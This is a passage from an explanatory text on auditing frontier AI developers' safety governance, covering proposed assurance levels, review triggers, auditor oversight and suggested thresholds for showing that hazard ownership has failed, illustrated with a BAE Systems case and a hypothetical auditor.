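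They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all developers of the most capable systems. They say the leading companies should soon move to the second, in which auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the organization. Irene's tests would probably need at least the second level, because most of them check a company's statements against other evidence.

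At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Neither this level nor the third is feasible yet. This matters because BAE Systems' managers deliberately gave their customer a false impression. An auditor who randomly sampled the company's own list would have had a good chance of noticing that 40 percent of the hazards were open, but could have missed this if the managers had also falsified the list.

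Brundage and colleagues also think an audit's conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. They would review governance periodically and again after a major release or a serious incident. For ownership, a reorganization should also trigger a review, because it can change half the owners in a week.

They propose a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of US public companies, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They admit that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI systems and could gain business from the proposal, although that does not make their account of the current gaps wrong.

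### Results that would show ownership is not working

A single case can show that ownership has failed if the possible harm is severe. Ownership has failed if staff have discussed a potentially deadly hazard for a week and no single person is responsible for deciding what to do about it. It has also failed if an owner asked for the power to limit such a hazard and got no reply, or if a product launched over the owner's objection and nobody accepted the risk.

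For less serious hazards, a single lapse proves little, and Irene needs a threshold. These are suggestions that a developer should adjust after its first audit:

| Result | Level that suggests failure |
|---|---|
| Findings from chats, logs and tickets with no entry | More than 10% |
| Owners who did not know that a hazard was theirs | More than 5% |
| Closed items that fail a retest | More than 10% |
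| Test findings with no decision after twice the time allowed | More than one in five |
| Backlog | Grows for three quarters with no decision about staffing, launches or risk |

Irene should also look at incidents that have already caused harm. Suppose the developer had ten last year. If six came from hazards that were on record and overdue for a decision, ownership failed in those six cases, even if the samples look good. If those six came instead from hazards nobody had noticed, the developer mainly needs better testing.

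H73 would fit neither group, because it was on record and the project team had made a decision about it. For such incidents, Irene has to ask what the owner knew at the time and whether anyone had challenged the decision. A project team that called H73 tolerable without reading the reports carefully would have had no good answer.
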